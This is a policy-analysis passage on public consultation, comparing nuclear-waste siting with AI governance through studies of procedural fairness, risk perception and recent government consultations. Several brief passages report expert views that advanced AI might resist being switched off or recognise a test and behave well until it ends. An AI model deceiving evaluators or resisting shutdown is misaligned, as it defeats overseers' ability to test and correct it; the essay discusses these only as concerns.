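The outcome also affects how fair people think the process was. In 25 of the 27 comparisons, those who got what they wanted rated the same procedure as fairer. This is a serious problem for any survey that links perceived fairness to acceptance, because both may reflect whether people got what they wanted. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues found something similar among 329 people who received topics for a university course. They cared whether the result was favourable, but not whether they had been told that a lecturer or an AI had chosen it.

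#### The same data, read differently

Werner and Marien's *Process vs. Outcome?* (2020) defends participation and argues that researchers should compare it with ordinary decisions by elected representatives, rather than with an ideal in which losers are as happy as winners. In all 12 of the paper's experiments, with 5,352 people in total, participants thought the participatory process was fairer, even when they disliked the outcome.

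Nine of the 12 experiments reuse the Swedish data, and the other three are Dutch. In one Dutch experiment, people watched a short cartoon about a plan to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. In one version of the cartoon, the council decided. In the other, 40 residents chosen by lottery discussed the plan for a day, and the municipality did what most of them wanted. The other two Dutch experiments used the same two procedures for choices between spending on police and spending on social workers.

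| | Esaiasson and colleagues | Werner and Marien |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Willingness to accept the decision | Fairness of the process |
| Average effect of the procedure | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Range | −0.04 to 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Average effect of getting one's way | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Range | 0.11 to 0.53 | 0.04 to 0.38 |

The two teams therefore disagree less than they seem to. A better procedure increases how fair people think a decision was nearly as much as getting the outcome they wanted does, but it makes them only slightly more willing to accept the decision.

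In a survey of 1,001 Swedish adults, researchers told people that either their council or a referendum had decided on a local ban on begging, a heated issue at the time. According to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, the referendum raised fairness ratings by 0.20 among losers, who did not get the outcome they wanted, and by only 0.06 among winners, who did. This is good evidence that participation matters most to those who lose. But in Esaiasson and colleagues' analysis of the same survey, the referendum raised acceptance of the decision by only 0.024, which was not statistically significant, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.416. The 0.024 estimate averages winners and losers, so it could hide a somewhat larger gain among the losers.

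Krütli's conclusion is also compatible with these results, because it compares a fair procedure with a fair distribution of the burden, not with getting the outcome one wants. People can sincerely care more about fair procedure than fair distribution and still refuse a repository near their home. Krütli also wrote seven years before Nagra named its preferred site, so the decision had not yet gone against anyone in Switzerland.

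None of the experiments lasted long enough to resemble a staged consultation. People may come to trust an agency after watching it keep its promises for ten years, but reading a paragraph about a referendum gives them no reason to trust the council more next year. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures might build trust in the authorities over time, even if they do little for a particular decision. But the stakes are much higher near a waste site than in planning a class party, and higher stakes may make procedure matter less. They cite earlier survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which procedure made no difference on issues that people found important.

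For now, a sponsor can expect a fair process to give people who dislike the outcome a better opinion of how the sponsor reached it, but not to lead many opponents of a repository to accept one.

Losers may see a decision process as slightly fairer if they hear from their own side. *S.I. 10 Effects on losers*, an online appendix to another experiment, covers 1,394 people who disliked a decision. Those who had seen a message from a politician on the losing side rated the process as fairer. A message that only lamented the result had about the same effect as a gracious one. The size of the winning majority made no detectable difference. If this holds for consultations, publishing the minority's own statement alongside the decision would be an easy way to help.

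### Citizens or experts?

The public may not trust a few dozen ordinary people with a technical question. Reedy, Anderson and Nowlin (2023) examined this in *Technical issues and engagement processes*, using a June 2014 survey of 1,609 Americans. Respondents imagined that a small rural community about 50 miles away had volunteered to host a temporary store for used nuclear fuel. Half read that a panel of citizens would decide whether to build it, and the other half read that a panel of experts would decide. Respondents rated the process, then imagined that the panel had decided to build.

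People's views of nuclear power were almost unrelated to how they felt about letting citizens decide, but those who thought its benefits outweighed its risks liked the expert panel more than others did. This is an advantage of citizen panels, since both sides are about equally willing to use them.

The advantage mostly disappeared once the panel had decided. Whichever panel made the decision, support for building the store was about 0.4 points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how far nuclear power's benefits outweighed its risks. People with egalitarian values were less likely to support a citizen panel's decision, although the researchers had expected them to support it. Reedy and colleagues call this "love the process, hate the product".

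The study doesn't report the average support in each half of the sample, so it doesn't show whether people would accept a decision to build a waste store more readily from citizens or from experts. It also didn't test responses to a decision to refuse the store, which would have shown whether nuclear power's supporters were as reluctant as its opponents to accept defeat.

People who had served on a trial jury and disliked it were less supportive of the citizen panel than people who had enjoyed jury service or had never served. This correlation can't show that the bad experience was the cause, but it suggests that a badly run first stage could leave a sponsor worse off than having no first stage.

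### Who feels represented?

People might be more likely to accept a mini-public if they think its members resemble them. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, cite earlier work in which people who saw members as "people like me" were more willing to accept an assembly's conclusions. To find out what kind of likeness matters, they ran two British surveys, with 1,151 and 576 people. Respondents repeatedly chose which of two invented candidates would represent them better. The candidates' age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and other characteristics varied at random.

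People cared most about candidates' politics. In a general assembly, a candidate's party mattered more to them than any demographic characteristic. In an assembly on climate change, party again mattered most when people could see it. Otherwise, they cared most about how worried the candidate was about the climate. One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". Others wanted to know whether candidates would listen and keep an open mind, which quotas cannot guarantee.

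Balancing a panel by age, sex and region may not balance its opinions. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing panels of 40 from their 1,151 respondents. With demographic quotas, about four of the 40 members would have had to be replaced by people with a different level of climate concern for the panel to match the whole group. That was no better than drawing names at random, and adding quotas for party hardly helped. A quota for climate concern itself cut the mismatch to between one and two members.

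This supports the South Korean organisers' decision to balance their participants by opinion on the reactors. However, people in the British surveys said who would represent them well, not whether they would accept a decision they disliked. Even if a panel reflects the public's opinions, some people will dislike its decision. Quotas for opinion may also tempt activists to lie about their views to get a seat, so organisers need to ask for people's views before they know how the answers will be used.

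### Acceptance without power

If people care about procedure, a government can try to win their acceptance by giving them a pleasant process and no influence. This is the strongest criticism of participation as a source of legitimacy. It is also old, since Arnstein put manipulation on the bottom rung of her ladder of participation. Esaiasson and colleagues quote Robert MacCoun's warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

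Esaiasson and colleagues combined a survey experiment with a real case to compare ways for politicians to respond to the public. Showing a willingness to listen and explain improved people's reactions to a decision more than following majority opinion did. A cynical minister could conclude that listening is easier than changing the policy and more effective at improving those reactions.

Fulay and colleagues unintentionally provide another example. They recruited 181 people online and asked them about policies such as raising the minimum wage. Some explored a chart of other participants and heard recordings of them describing their lives. Everyone then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the chart thought the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. The participants had no power over the actual minimum wage, so influence can't explain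 the gain in perceived legitimacy. The chart may simply have helped people understand why others disagreed, which is valuable in itself. But a sponsor could use the same tool to make people more willing to accept a decision it had already made.

In the cartoon used in the Dutch experiments, the municipality always carried out the majority's choice. Most real mini-publics only advise, and the experiments don't show whether people would respond as well to a forum without power. A sponsor therefore can't assume that its advisory panel will get the same fairness ratings.

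A common reply to the criticism is that manufactured acceptance collapses when people discover they had no influence, but the evidence for this is thin. In the study of politicians' responses, listening and explaining worked only if people believed that the politicians had paid attention, and the losers found this hard to believe. Sham participation is therefore least likely to convince the losers, whose consent is needed most.

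One of the Swedish school experiments comes closer to testing discovery. Each class voted on what to do with its money, and in some classes the experimenters helped the losing option by making everyone vote again. This interference lowered acceptance by 0.135, or about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. That is one of the largest effects of procedure in Esaiasson and colleagues' 27 comparisons, but it is smaller than the effect of the outcome in the same experiment. However, the students saw the interference as it happened, and people might be much angrier to discover years later that an agency had chosen the site before the first meeting.

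Krütli suggests that a violation of fairness "might have a 'long memory'", and complaints at the 2013 Cigéo debate about the 2005–06 debate are consistent with this. In Gyeongju, however, most of the residents' panel supported expanding the spent-fuel store despite talk of a broken promise. Neither case is a reliable test of the idea, because people had other reasons for their views.

Both sides probably exaggerate how much the procedure affects acceptance. If a genuinely better procedure raises acceptance by only about 0.04, a fake one is unlikely to raise it much more. Even the Army Corps of Engineers' well-run meetings did not win support for its projects. Manipulation is a bigger danger when people have no strong preference, as on a technical question that is new to them, because their acceptance then depends less on the outcome and more on the procedure.

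Some sham processes are never discovered, so the risk of exposure can't be relied on to keep sponsors honest. The people deceived are wronged even if they never find out. An evaluator who finds high acceptance should therefore check what power participants had before calling the process a success.

### A short survey plan

The sponsor should pay for the survey, but somebody independent should run it and publish the results, whatever they are. It should cover three groups: everyone who took part, a random sample of the public, and an extra sample of people living near the site, who would otherwise be too few to analyse. Those who lost out from the decision will come from all three groups.

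| When | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Before the decision | Which outcome do you want, and how strongly? Who do you think will decide? |
| A month after the decision-maker's reply | How fair was the process? How willing are you to accept the decision? What, if anything, did participation change? |
| At the next gate, or after two years | The same questions again, and whether you would take part in the next stage |

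In the second round, the survey company gives a random half of the public sample a short, accurate account of the consultation before asking its questions. The other half reads only the decision. Comparing the people in each half who dislike the decision shows whether knowing about the consultation makes it more acceptable to them. If the participants could only advise, the account has to make that clear.

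It is worth agreeing beforehand which answers would count as failure, since afterwards almost any result can look encouraging.

| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Losers who read about the consultation are no more willing to accept the decision | Participation has not made it more legitimate to the public |
| Participants rate the process highly, but losers near the site do not | The process satisfied its guests and missed the people most affected |
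| Most people think the participants decided, when they only advised | Acceptance rests partly on a mistake |
| Losers' acceptance falls after they have seen what the decision-maker did with the proposals | The process promised more than it delivered |
| Participants who lost would not take part again | The next stage will hear mainly from winners |

The Swedish experiments show that people can rate a process as fair without becoming more willing to accept the decision, so a high fairness rating alone should not count as success. People who drop out between rounds should get a follow-up call, since the angriest may be the first to stop answering.

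The sample also has to be large. The Swedish begging survey, with 1,001 people, measured the effect of procedure on acceptance with a margin of error of about 0.035. If the decision went against only half of such a sample, the margin for those losers would be about 0.05, which is larger than the average effect in the experiments. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 3,000 losers, or perhaps 6,000 people in all. A national government choosing a repository can afford a survey of that size, but a small council probably can't, and would learn more from long interviews with thirty people who lost.

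## How perceptions of nuclear and AI risk differ, and whether that matters

Nuclear waste frightens most people far more than it frightens the engineers who handle it. By contrast, many people use AI every day, and some of the people most worried about frontier AI are specialists. If people must see a danger in roughly the same way before they can usefully discuss it, staged consultation might suit nuclear waste but not AI.

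### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people feared some technologies much more than the expected number of deaths seemed to justify. They asked people to rate hazards on scales such as how voluntary the risk is, how much control people have over it, and whether it kills one person at a time or thousands at once. Researchers now call this the psychometric approach. By 1987 Slovic could compare 81 hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas, on 18 scales.

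Many of the scales overlapped. If people rated a hazard as uncontrollable, for instance, they usually rated it as catastrophic too. Slovic therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores. If each hazard has two scores, *D* and *U*, its average rating on any scale is roughly *aD* + *bU*, where *a* and *b* show how closely that scale follows each score. This reduces 1,458 average ratings (81 hazards on 18 scales) to two scores per hazard, but loses some detail.

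The first score, *D*, is dread. It is high for hazards that people think are uncontrollable, deadly, capable of killing many at once, and unfair in who bears them. The second, *U*, is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood by scientists. Dread mattered more. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas specialists' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. (The scores are averages, so they hide how much individuals disagree about a hazard.)

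Nuclear waste scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman) reports a survey in which interviewers asked 3,334 Americans for the first things that came to mind about an underground repository. They gave exactly 10,000 answers, and the four most common were "dangerous", "danger", "death" and "pollution". Only 37 answers were "safe", and almost nobody mentioned electricity.

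### Where AI would go on the map

Recent studies of AI use the same kind of rating scales but ask different questions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked people to rate short scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* rated tasks by how subjective they are and how risky an AI's mistake would be, and notes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. Neither set of questions measures dread or unfamiliarity, so AI's position on Slovic's map is still partly a guess.

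AI would probably score high on unfamiliarity, because it is new and its workings are invisible. Its dread score would depend on what people had in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to use it and can ignore the answer, but a defendant has no such choice when a judge relies on one. AI would therefore probably be scattered across the map, while nuclear waste is close to a single point. Brauner and colleagues used 71 scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat".

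*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans were most concerned about unintended consequences, and that their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025 even as more people used AI applications. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main problem, although one year is a short time and the survey covered AI science and scientists rather than the products people had been using. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) does list familiarity, along with trust and privacy, among the influences on how risky people think AI is, but it finds little systematic research on how those perceptions form.

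The bigger contrast with nuclear waste is in perceived benefits. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) modelled people's overall view of each AI scenario. Perceived benefit had a weight of 0.71 and perceived risk a weight of −0.50, while the scenario's likelihood made little difference. The sample was German (Dolan, 2025, *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*), so the weights may differ elsewhere.

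Part of this contrast comes from comparing AI with nuclear waste, which remains after people have used the electricity. Nuclear power would be a fairer comparison, since people could still lose its benefits. But the contrast matters for anyone modelling an AI consultation on one about a waste repository, which deals mainly with how to share a burden. People consulted about AI will also want to know what they would have to give up.

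### A known material and a moving target

Physicists can predict how nuclear waste will decay. Plutonium-239, one of its longer-lived ingredients, loses half its remaining atoms about every 24,100 years, so about 6 per cent is left after 100,000 years. People who dread the waste and people who don't can both accept this figure, but they argue about whether the rock and the canisters will contain the waste.

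The danger from an AI model does not decline at a predictable rate, as radioactivity does. It depends on what the model can do, who uses it and which safeguards work, and a new version can change all of these. The danger also has no fixed location, so lay people cannot visit a site as the Zurich panel visited its failed landfill.

AI is also hard to picture. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* compares it with genetics, where people can at least imagine DNA as a code and gene editing as snipping. Developers make many important choices about an AI model by deciding what it should optimise for. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model step by step to reduce its errors, in a mathematical space that most people can't visualise. As a result, most public engagement concerns AI's applications and interfaces, and specialists keep control of the core design.

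The technical difficulty of AI is a real obstacle to public participation, but it is easy to exaggerate. The Swiss panel questioned the safety case for a repository without calculating radiation doses. People can likewise say what error rate they would accept from a medical chatbot, or who should test it, without following the mathematics. But they need to know which system they are discussing, because an answer about a medical chatbot doesn't apply to a model that can write malware.

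### The public and the specialists

The public and most specialists disagreed sharply about the risk of nuclear waste. In a telephone survey in late 1989, interviewers asked more than 2,500 people in the United States how close they would be willing to live to various facilities. The median answer for an underground nuclear waste repository was 200 miles, twice the distance for a chemical-waste landfill, the next least acceptable facility. Yet Slovic and colleagues quote one specialist who called high-level waste disposal "a non-risk".

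Ignorance explains only part of this gap. In the national sample, 68.1 per cent disagreed that the Department of Energy could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully. They had good reason, since the department's weapons plants had contaminated large areas. Slovic and colleagues compare lost trust to catching a bookkeeper embezzling, after which a hundred honest days do little to restore confidence. Over the next two years, the share of Nevada respondents who would vote against the Yucca Mountain repository rose from 69.4 to 80.2 per cent.

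For AI, the direction of the gap between specialists and the public depends on which specialists are surveyed. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about a range of AI scenarios. The academics thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. The two groups agreed fairly well about AI that makes medical diagnoses and about criminals using AI. They differed more over AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

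A panel of specialists in AI risk was much more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 how much harm each of 24 risks would do over the next five years if organisations and governments did not change course. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel may over-represent people who were already concerned.

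The public's worries seem more ordinary. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, reports that people worried more about immediate harms such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and that dramatic warnings did not displace those worries. The risk specialists also considered harms other than extinction. They included false information among their five most severe risks and thought inequality and unemployment could be catastrophic even with sensible precautions.

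Public concern about AI is widespread but seems less intense than the concern in Nevada. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, an opinion piece arguing for more consultation, Rose (2026) says that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but he doesn't give the wording of the question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also find support for strong regulation, but report that people rank AI low among the issues facing their country. Several of them work for campaign groups that would presumably have preferred a higher ranking. An open meeting about AI could therefore attract few people from the worried majority, which is another argument for choosing participants by lottery.

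### Specialists who disagree with each other

Specialists in nuclear waste have long disagreed about details, such as how fast copper corrodes, while AI specialists disagree about what kind of thing they are studying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and sorted their beliefs into two groups. Some see future AI as a tool without goals of its own, while others see it as an agent that will develop drives to protect itself and gain control once it is advanced enough.

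One statement in the survey was "we can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly". Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check directly), 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it.

People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so a lack of reading may not explain why other experts are less worried. The survey also measured familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all acquire resources and resist being switched off. The correlation between knowing that idea and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, so more reading would probably not settle the disagreement.

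#### What a 21.5 per cent chance means

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are easy to misread, because "catastrophe" can mean something much less severe than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons development, a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The panel's definition included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues also mention a separate tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. The two figures can both be right, because they cover different outcomes over different periods.

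The study gives a range of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around the panel's average of 21.5 per cent. This range shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how widely the experts disagreed. The average could be the same whether every expert said about 20 per cent or a fifth of them were certain of disaster and the rest saw no danger.

The estimates also look odd when combined. Even with practical precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be above 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. The estimates imply a lower figure than this because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped somebody build a biological weapon could count under two headings. Anyone quoting the estimates in a briefing should explain this first. Saeri and colleagues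 describe the estimates as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

### Does a consultation need a shared picture of the danger?

Some people would conclude that AI isn't ready for this kind of consultation, because participants who picture different dangers may be answering different questions. Suppose a panel votes 60 to 40 to slow the development of frontier AI. If some voters were worried about their jobs, others about fake videos and a few about extinction, the government would not know what to do next, since a slower pace might help protect jobs but do nothing about fake videos.

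Experts can also interpret the same risk differently. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel written definitions and a detailed scale of harm, but acknowledge that members may still have imagined different routes to the same catastrophe. When the panel rated risks to the welfare of AI systems themselves, several experts said their scores reflected confusion about the question. Members of the public who have only a weekend are unlikely to interpret the risks more consistently without help.

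A neutral briefing for participants would also be harder to write for AI than for nuclear power. South Korea's organisers could write a neutral chapter on the basic science of reactors and let each side argue its case separately. Organisers writing an equivalent chapter on AI would have to state whether advanced systems are tools or might act as agents, and specialists disagree about this. It is also unclear how much space each view should get, because a survey of academics would suggest a different majority view from a survey of risk specialists.

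The nuclear programmes consulted the public before people agreed about the danger. Canada's hearings in the 1990s brought together people who read the same evidence in opposite ways, and their disagreement was one reason for consulting them. If governments had to wait for everyone to agree about a danger, they could consult people only when they least needed to.

The nuclear record is not entirely reassuring, though. Sweden got furthest in Östhammar, where people had lived beside reactors for decades, and Swiss residents mostly trusted their experts. Places where people started out with very different views of the danger, such as Nevada, often ended in deadlock. These cases suggest that a consultation can start without a shared view of the risk but may find it harder to end in agreement. (Yucca Mountain is a poor test, because Congress had chosen the site without asking Nevada.)

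Opponents in the nuclear debate disagreed about how dangerous the waste was, but they knew they were all talking about the same waste. People discussing AI may lack that shared subject. Organisers of an AI consultation can supply some of it by describing a particular system, harm and period of time, without getting participants to agree on how likely the harm is.

#### Asking about evidence instead of odds

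Participants can also discuss what a developer should have to show before going ahead, even if they disagree about the size of the risk. This works best for cheap safeguards. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a safeguard costing *C* would prevent a fraction *e* of such disasters. The safeguard is worth having if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

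In the invented example below, the disaster would cost $100 billion and each safeguard would prevent half of such disasters. One participant puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent.

| Safeguard | Cost | Worth it if the chance is above | At 1% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | $50 million | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| A delay of several months | $5 billion | 10% | No | Yes |
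| A long ban | $25 billion | 50% | No | No |

The two participants' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of twenty, but they disagree only about the delay. In real decisions, people don't measure everything in dollars and will dispute the costs as well. Still, the example shows why asking people for a probability can start an unnecessary argument. It is better to find out which safeguards they disagree about, and then whether different risk estimates are the reason.

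Discussing evidence can revive the original dispute, however, over whether AI is a tool or an agent. A developer can show that a tool is safe by testing it thoroughly, but a model that might be an agent could recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Saeri and colleagues' definition of dangerous capabilities includes deception and situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. Participants who take this possibility seriously will want other evidence, perhaps from researchers who can examine the model's inner workings. They may find that nobody can supply it yet, and then they will have to decide whether to go ahead without it.

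### Opinions before and after

People would have less need to start with a shared picture of AI risk if discussion brought their views closer together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" was 50 per cent before the event and 70 per cent afterwards. After the event, 96 per cent of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

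People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change. This is a concern for mini-publics, because most of their members will be new to the subject and may be easily swayed by whoever speaks first.

The audience was very different from a mini-public, though. People had chosen to attend a talk on AI, and their starting estimate was extremely high. They listened for an evening, whereas members of a mini-public question witnesses from several sides over a few days. The study argues that the changes reflect people updating their beliefs, partly because those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident. But that correlation is only 0.29, and a persuasive speaker could also produce it. The rise in the median also doesn't show whether people's views became more alike, since everyone's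 estimates could have risen by a similar amount.

The two deliberative polls on nuclear power, in Japan and South Korea, moved opinion in opposite directions, so there is no strong reason to expect deliberation on AI to make people more worried or less. An organiser could learn more by surveying participants when they arrive, after they read the briefing and after they talk to each other. Half the groups, chosen at random, could hear from the worried specialists first, and the other half from the less worried ones. If the two halves ended up with very different views, the order of speakers would have had too much influence.

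### Which differences change the design

The gap between how the public and specialists perceive AI risk doesn't require a new method. Nuclear waste agencies have dealt with a wider gap and more anger, and their experience suggests paying more attention to who runs the process than to correcting people's estimates. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or industry to deal with AI safeguards, which is a reason to keep developers from running the process alone. AI's exact position on Slovic's map matters even less than the gap. A sponsor could use a high dread score to predict demands for strict rules, but not to judge whether those demands were justified.

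The difference between the hazards changes the design of a consultation, because one on AI has to redefine its subject at every stage. A Swiss resident who joined the repository debate in 2011 was still discussing the same kind of waste in 2022. A panel that returns to AI after two years may be discussing systems with quite different abilities, and if its answer changes, nobody can tell why unless the organisers kept the original description. They could then ask returning members to judge both the old scenario and the new one, which would help separate changes in opinion from changes in the technology.

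The disagreement among specialists changes the briefing most. Organisers could ask specialists from each camp to write down what they expect AI systems to do by the next stage, and what result would change their minds. Participants could then check these predictions when they met again. Some predictions, particularly those about extinction, will be too vague to test or too distant to help, and participants will have to judge the remaining disagreement as they would any other dispute between experts.

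## What public consultations on AI have done so far

Governments, companies and charities have consulted the public about AI for years. The PAVE Case Book, an online collection that researchers launched in July 2026, describes more than 80 participatory processes on AI from the past five years. They involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

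These totals don't show what anyone did with the answers. It is more useful to judge a process by whether the public considered a choice that was still open, whether a decision-maker had to respond, whether participants received a reply with reasons, and whether anything changed as a result. The last is the hardest to establish, because a government that adopts a proposal may have been planning to do so anyway.

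### Comments in three countries

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared government consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They listed everyone whose comments the governments had published and grouped them by how they described themselves. They also examined how officials prepared people to comment, how widely they advertised the consultations, and whether they could show that they had used the comments. They then placed each country on a scale, similar to Arnstein's ladder, that runs from informing people to letting them decide.

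Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week, from 29 January to 6 February 2024, to comment on a draft plan for ethical and sustainable AI. It had released the draft two days earlier but did not attach it to the call for comments, and at least one person complained of trouble finding it. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media with only five days left. It received 73 responses, more than half of them from academics, and published the final plan six days after the deadline.

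The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. Staff had six days, which was enough time to read the 73 responses but hardly enough to rethink a national plan. The final plan kept the draft's structure and content, and did not mark any changes that came from the public.

The American consultation, also in early 2024, came closest to addressing frontier AI. It concerned powerful models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran the consultation, had not decided whether to recommend restricting such releases, so the public was commenting on an open question. But the agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.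 It received 326 comments, about one for every million Americans.

On 21 March, with six days left to comment, the head of the agency said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns". The agency's report in July recommended monitoring the risks of open models rather than restricting them, which was the outcome anonymous commenters wanted, as they had strongly favoured open models. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the report did not show how the comments had influenced it, so there is no way to tell whether the commenters persuaded anyone.

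Australia did considerably better. Its industry department published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, took comments for two months in mid-2023, and received 510 written submissions. It also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables with 204 in total. Australians may have been keener to comment because a royal commission reported during the same period on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued people for welfare debts. In January 2024 the department published an interim response that matched public concerns with planned actions and addressed some individual submissions, including one from an anonymous member of the public. Commenters had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group that worked on designing safeguards until that September.

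Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia, since they also report that public comments influenced the creation of a temporary expert advisory group there, which is a modest result but more than an acknowledgement.

They also criticise all three governments for hearing from less than 1 per cent of the population. This is an odd standard, because 1 per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, while South Korea consulted only 471 people about its two reactors and could make a much better claim to have heard from the public. Their complaint that the consultations mainly reached insiders is stronger, because none of the governments advertised widely. That complaint fits Colombia best. In the United States, 74 per cent of comments came from individuals, and a third of those were anonymous, so it's hard to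 know how many came from insiders.

### Canada's summary by AI

Additional comments take more work to read, so they don't necessarily make a consultation better. In October 2025 Canada's government asked for views on its next AI strategy. More than 11,300 participants gave about 64,600 answers to its 26 questions, an average of about six each, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The ministry calls this the largest consultation in its history.

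The Canadian government took its own aims for granted in most of its consultation questions. It asked how to speed up the safe adoption of AI, grow Canadian AI companies, attract investment and build public trust, but did not directly ask whether faster adoption was a good idea. Respondents could still write that they wanted slower adoption, and the summary includes warnings about premature deployment and exaggerated claims for generative AI.

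Canada's consultation on its AI strategy lasted 30 days. Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and individuals with a full workload. Human rights groups made a similar complaint in an open letter, which led to a rival consultation.

Officials analysed the answers using survey software and four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models sorted the answers into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. The ministry said this was months faster than traditional methods. All four companies sell AI, so they have an interest in a strategy to increase its use. This gives sceptics a reason to distrust the summary, though it doesn't show that the models distorted anything.

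The ministry required the system to sort at least 90 per cent of answers correctly, but did not publish its prompts or explain how it measured success, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. With a 10 per cent error rate, the system could have misfiled about 6,500 answers. Random errors would hardly affect the broad themes, but it would matter a good deal if the models mostly misread unusual opinions, which a government is least likely to have heard already. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the ministry as saying that it took some of the summary's text directly from the models.

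A more basic flaw is that the summary doesn't report how many people held each view. The French safety authority's summary of comments on Cigéo has the same flaw. For example, the AI summary describes respondents as having "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, which could mean most of them or a few hundred. Geist (2026) criticises the report on these results in *An Illusion of Consensus*, though the summary does acknowledge near the end that people were divided between optimism and scepticism.

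BetaKit tried to measure the division by counting keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 per cent. Environmental harms came up in 27 per cent and productivity in 21 per cent, although the ministry had emphasized productivity. These counts are rough, because someone who wrote that privacy worries were exaggerated would still count as mentioning a harm. They also cover only people who chose to respond, so they can't show how divided Canadians are. The ministry's decision to publish the full data is worth copying, because BetaKit could not have done the analysis without it.

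The government launched the strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap'* (2026) reports that it includes free AI training and plans for laws on chatbot safety and surveillance pricing (using data about customers to set the prices they see). Respondents had asked for education and stronger regulation, so the strategy reflects some of their concerns, but its main aim is faster adoption, which the government had wanted before it consulted the public. The law firm Torys, in *AI for All* (2026), describes the strategy as synthesising the submissions, but participants can't learn from a synthesis why the government rejected their proposals.

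### Companies ask about their models' rules

Technology companies can act on public views faster than governments, because they can revise a model's rules without passing a law. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech driven deliberative projects* examines projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Each company was both sponsor and decision-maker, so the results did not have to be passed to a separate body.

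#### Collective Constitutional AI

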